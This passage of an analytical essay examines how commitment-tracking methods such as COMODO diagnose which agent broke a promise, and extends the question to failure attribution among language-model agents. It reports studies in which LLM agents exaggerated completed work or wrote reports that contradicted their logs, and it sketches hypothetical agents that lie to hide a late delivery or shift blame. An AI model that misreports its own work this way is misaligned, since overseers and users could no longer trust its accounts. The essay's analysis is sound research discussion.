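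A rule in the paper's appendix could give an earlier warning. It adds UPS's 24 hours to the latest time at which the office may package the order. In the first run this gives 41 + 24 = 65, which is past hour 48, and Amazon could calculate this as soon as it confirmed the order at hour 17. In the repaired run the sum is 37 + 24 = 61, so that chain would also be improper under the rule until the office packaged the order.

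### What the COMODO theorems guarantee

Kafalı and Torroni prove two theorems about the questioning procedure by comparing it with an imaginary observer who knows every commitment. The soundness theorem states that if a check reports an improper delegation, the observer would also find it improper. The completeness theorem states that for every improper delegation the observer would find, there is some agent from which a check can find it.

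The second theorem is weaker than the abstract's description of a procedure "able to find all improper delegations" of a commitment. A single check by one customer may not find them all. Suppose the customer has arranged for a bank to pay Amazon, but the bank's deadline is too late. The customer's agent finds this improper delegation in its own records and reports it. Under the rules, the agent asks Amazon only if it has no delegations left to consider, so it does not check whether Amazon's arrangement with UPS is also improper. A check that starts with Amazon would find any problem with that arrangement.

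Both theorems assume that REC gives each agent sound and complete answers about its own commitments. *Monitoring Time-Aware Commitments Within Agent-Based Simulation Environments* (Chesani, Mello and colleagues, 2011) reports that REC is always sound, but is complete and certain to terminate only if its rules are "acyclic and bounded". Roughly, this means that no rule may depend on its own conclusion, and the reasoning may not grow without limit. The rules for questioning also assume that every agent truthfully reports the result of its own check.

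Kafalı and Torroni acknowledge that their results may not generalize because they studied a single case from online commerce. They have not tested whether their language can express contracts in other fields. The language cannot express alternatives or a promise to keep something true over a period, and it does not cover the permissions and prohibitions common in healthcare rules. The code in the appendix covers one agent's reasoning about its own records, but not the rules by which agents question each other. To run the example, a user pastes in that agent's rules and a list of events.

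## What these methods need before an agent can be held to account

The abstract of COMODO opens with the difficulty of working out "whom is accountable for what" when the parties to a contract delegate their duties. Kafalı and Torroni offer the system as help with this, but they rely on an "intuitive notion" of accountability instead of defining it. In that notion, an agent that takes on a promised task becomes responsible for it. The viewpoint article *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) uses a fuller notion, in which an accountable agent has to answer for what it did and keep suitable logs, and debate, judgment and remedy follow.

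COMODO and the 2012 diagnosis procedure could give a judge a starting point by identifying which agent failed to do what for whom. How far the judge can rely on that finding depends on whether the agents' records agree, whether the agents report them truthfully, and whether a broken promise is a good guide to blame.

### Preventing a mismatch or diagnosing it afterwards

A customer and a store that have recorded different delivery dates cannot agree on whether the store is late. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, set out to prevent such disagreements. They call two agents aligned if the debtor concludes that a commitment holds whenever the creditor does. Messages take time to arrive, so even well-designed agents can lose alignment. In one example, a bookseller offers Alice a book for $12 and then withdraws the offer while her payment is on its way. Alice concludes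 that the bookseller owes her a book, but the bookseller concludes that she paid too late.

Their method has a rule that the creditor must tell the debtor when the condition of a promise has come true. Suppose Alice has promised to meet Bob at the lake if the sky is clear. Bob can see the sky, but Alice is in a basement, so Bob has to tell her. In Case I, the bank confirmed the payment to the customer on day 3 but to the store only on day 5. Under this rule, the customer would forward the confirmation to the store on day 3, and both would expect delivery between days 3 and 8.

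Kafalı and Torroni consider these notices "overkill" for large-scale online commerce. Most purchases go as planned, and the agents then reach the same conclusions without them, so comparing records only after a failure may take less effort. They add that a late notice would cause the mismatch it is meant to prevent.

In *Generalized Commitment Alignment*, Chopra and Singh (2015) revised the method and addressed its communication overhead, which Kafalı, Chesani and Torroni had raised in 2010. They consider notices "essential for correct reasoning" when no agent sees every event, and suggest that agents could send fewer messages by attaching notices to ones they are already sending. The revision also removes several restrictions. The original method required each sender's messages to arrive in the order they were sent, and it guaranteed alignment only when no message was in transit, which may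 never happen in a busy system. It also didn't distinguish between purchases by the same customer, so cancelling one order could affect another. The new version numbers each transaction and needs fewer kinds of notice. Chopra and Singh sketch a proof that agents that send the required notices will progress toward alignment, provided that every message eventually arrives.

Neither the 2012 paper nor the 2015 revision measures the overhead of notices or diagnosis. For a purchase, though, sending one short message seems a small burden compared with diagnosing the problem after the customer has gone without the book.

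The objection about late notices is harder to answer, because "eventually" sets no date. If the customer's notice also reached the store on day 5, the store would still expect to deliver between days 5 and 10. The contract could avoid this by counting the five days from the date the bank confirmed the payment, if the notice stated that date. The store would then learn on day 5 that it had until day 8. To make up for the bank's delay, it would have to call the courier at once instead of waiting two days as it did in Case I. A store might refuse such a contract for that reason.

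Notices would remove many misalignments, so the diagnosis could find the culprit in more cases. Diagnosis would still be needed for cases like Case II, where the customer and the store agreed on the dates throughout but the courier was late.

### One false answer

Kafalı and Torroni assume that agents are "always honest and collaborative during diagnosis". They argue that an agent may cause a failure by accident and still have reason to help explain it, such as protecting its reputation. Their test program treats cooperation as a further commitment that requires each agent to answer a diagnosis request faithfully by a deadline. The requesting agent can detect a missed deadline but has no way to tell whether a reply is true.

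The courier in Case II had from day 5 to day 8 to deliver but took until day 10, and one false date would be enough to hide this failure. Suppose that on day 9 the courier tells the store's agent that the request came on day 7 and that it has until day 10. The rules treat this as a misalignment, to be resolved by adopting the courier's false window. The store has a record of making the request on day 5, but no rule requires it to check the courier's answer against that record, so it passes the answer on to the customer's agent, which replaces days 3 to 8 with days 7 to 10. When the book arrives on day 10, the customer's records show a fulfilled promise, just as in Case I.

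The store could also lie. Every answer from the courier reaches the customer through the store, so the store could blame the courier without asking it anything. The customer cannot see the contract between the store and the courier and could not check the store's claim.

Signed records would prevent some of these lies. If the courier had to return a signed and dated receipt for every request, the store could produce the receipt for day 5. A log that only the store kept would not prove the date, because the store could have written any date in it. A shared log that nobody could alter would also stop agents from changing or backdating entries after a failure.

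However, a signature shows who made a statement but doesn't prove that the statement is true. A courier could sign a false record saying that it left the book at the customer's door on day 7, and only outside evidence, such as a photograph or the customer's signature, could settle the dispute. The store may also be unable to prove that its request arrived if the courier never signs a receipt. A log open to all the parties would reveal contracts that the store and the courier may want to keep private. They could limit this by keeping signed receipts to themselves and disclosing only the relevant ones after a failure.

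### From a broken promise to blame

Kafalı and Torroni write that the bank's late notice caused the misalignment in Case I, but their procedure does not identify the bank as the cause, because the bank broke no promise under the contract rules they publish with the example. The bank promises the customer that it will confirm a payment within three days, and it does so in two. The only rule between the bank and the store is that the store records a payment as verified when the bank's message arrives. Nothing obliges the bank to send that message by a certain date, or at all. The customer's question would not reach the bank anyway, because the agents pass questions only along the chain of promises to deliver the book.

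The bank could remedy this by promising the store to pass on each confirmation within a day. It would then be in breach after day 4, but neither the customer nor the store could detect this alone. The customer knows that the bank confirmed the payment on day 3, but not when the store heard about it. The store heard on day 5, but doesn't know when the bank confirmed the payment. The two would have to compare events as well as promises, and Kafalı and Torroni say they were working on such an exchange. The notice that Chopra and Singh require would also give the store both dates.

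Even when the procedure identifies a culprit, it establishes little about blame. Kafalı and Torroni explain that for any culprit it finds, the agent's operation could have gone differently in a way that avoided the violation. That could be as true of a courier delayed by a flood as of one that forgot the parcel. It is also true of the bank in Case I, although the bank broke no promise. If the bank had notified the store on day 3, and the store and the courier had then worked at the same pace, the book would have arrived on day 8, just in time.

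Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2021), in *Exception Handling in Multiagent Organizations*, consider the reasons for a violation, which Kafalı and Torroni leave out. They criticize systems that treat every violation as a deliberate choice and respond with a sanction. An agent may fail because of conditions outside its control, and punishing it then does not get the task done. They extend JaCaMo, a platform for programming organizations in which agents take on roles and the duties attached to them. The extension adds a duty to report certain failures, with specified information about the circumstances, and requires a designated agent to deal with each report.

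*Exception handling in multi-agent oriented programming* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a patient describes symptoms to a doctor, who sends a prescription to a pharmacist, who delivers the medicine. If the medicine has not arrived after five days, the patient's agent checks whether the doctor has prescribed anything. If not, the agent sends the doctor the symptoms again, with the date of the first message, in case that message was lost. If the doctor has prescribed something, the agent reports the problem to the pharmacist.

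In Case I, this approach could oblige the bank to report and explain a delayed confirmation, even if the delay broke no promise. But someone has to design the organization and assign the roles. The agents also need shared information. The patient's agent can check on the doctor only because JaCaMo makes the state of each goal visible, whereas Kafalı and Torroni's agents belong to different owners and have no such common view. Reports could still contain false details, because Baldoni and colleagues' rules restrict who may report a failure and under what conditions, but don't check whether the details are true.

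### Tracing failures among language-model agents

Many newer agents run on large language models, which produce text and choose actions based on patterns learned from large collections of writing. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make purchases through accounts their users connect. If such an agent orders a book that does not arrive, its user faces the same question as the customer in Case II, but the agents involved may have made their promises in ordinary sentences instead of a formal notation.

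Several studies since 2025 have tested whether a program can identify the agent responsible for a failure from a log of what the agents did. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 systems of language-model agents working together to answer questions. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and choose the earliest if several qualify. Three experts spent 23 to 31 hours each labeling the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Language models given the same logs identified the right agent in at best 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

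Those logs contained what the agents produced but not the instructions and messages they received. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded both inputs and outputs for 220 failures in three systems. The table gives their results for a diagnosing agent that could search these records. In the last row, the agent could also rerun parts of the task to test possible causes of the failure.

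| Evidence available | Right agent | Right step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

In these tests, the diagnosing agent knew the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, accuracy with full records fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent at fault and 26.1% for identifying the step where it failed. The models tested included Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are older than the strongest models of late 2026, so newer ones may do better. Zhu (2026) reports in *StepFinder* that, on the failures Zhang and colleagues collected, its method found the right step more often than methods based on language models and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. Long records are still difficult for existing methods, according to *DCFA* (2026).

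The gap between the two columns matters for accountability. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times during a task, so a program can identify the right agent but the wrong step. The agent's owner would then have to answer for an action that did not cause the failure.

Researchers also disagree about which agent to blame. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, misses it. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the first agent is responsible because its mistake came earliest. Chen and colleagues hold the checker responsible because the system could still have recovered until the check failed. *ASCon* (2026) avoids the choice by allowing several agents to be at fault for one failure. A record of commitments would show whether any agent had promised to check the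 fact, but it would not settle which definition is better.

Sometimes none of the agents is at fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out faulty tests and broken software environments before blaming an agent, and recording a case as unresolved if the evidence fits several causes. The 2012 procedure has no "unresolved" verdict.

In these studies, the diagnosing program also has a log of the whole system, which a developer may have but a customer does not. Even the outputs-only test includes every agent's output, while the customer in Case II sees only its own dealings with the bank, the store and the courier. Kafalı and Torroni designed their procedure for that situation, but it connects two promises only if both describe the thing promised in identical terms. A language-model agent that writes "your book should be with you by Friday" would first have to turn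 this into a dated commitment, and the store's and courier's agents would have to describe the delivery in the same way.

### Promises made by language-model agents

Some recent work applies commitment research to these agents. *Empty Commitments* (2026) draws on Singh and Yolum for the idea that a commitment is a relation between agents that passes through defined states, and for the distinction between committing oneself and committing others. It applies these ideas to agents that promise things they have no means of doing, such as an agent that might promise to send a reminder the next day but cannot act after the conversation ends.

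*Empty Commitments* also cites 2026 studies in which agents exaggerated the work they had completed or wrote reports that differed from their own logs. Such agents would not meet the 2012 procedure's assumption of honesty, even if they did not mean to deceive. An agent could also escape blame because it forgot a commitment. If a store's agent promised a delivery in one conversation and kept no record of it, the diagnosis under Definition 13 would be misalignment.

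An agent also has to know when a promise no longer binds it. In commitment research the creditor can release the debtor, which Chopra and Singh list among the basic operations on commitments. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tests whether language models respect that rule in a simulated workplace with scripted messages. Smaller models still kept promises after the creditor had released them. Larger models, and models that reason before answering, dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models obeyed a bystander who reinstated a promise. Stating the rule corrected some of these errors, but correcting others required information about the promise's current state, which an agent can record in its own ledger. REC keeps a similar record for Kafalı's agents.

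Even if a diagnosis identifies a language-model agent, it may be unclear which company should answer for the failure. The program that runs the agent, the language model and the tools it uses may come from different suppliers. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the relations between them as promises and makes the program responsible for acting on the model's advice, however bad that advice is. On this view, if a purchasing agent orders the wrong book because of an error by the model, the program that placed the order is responsible.
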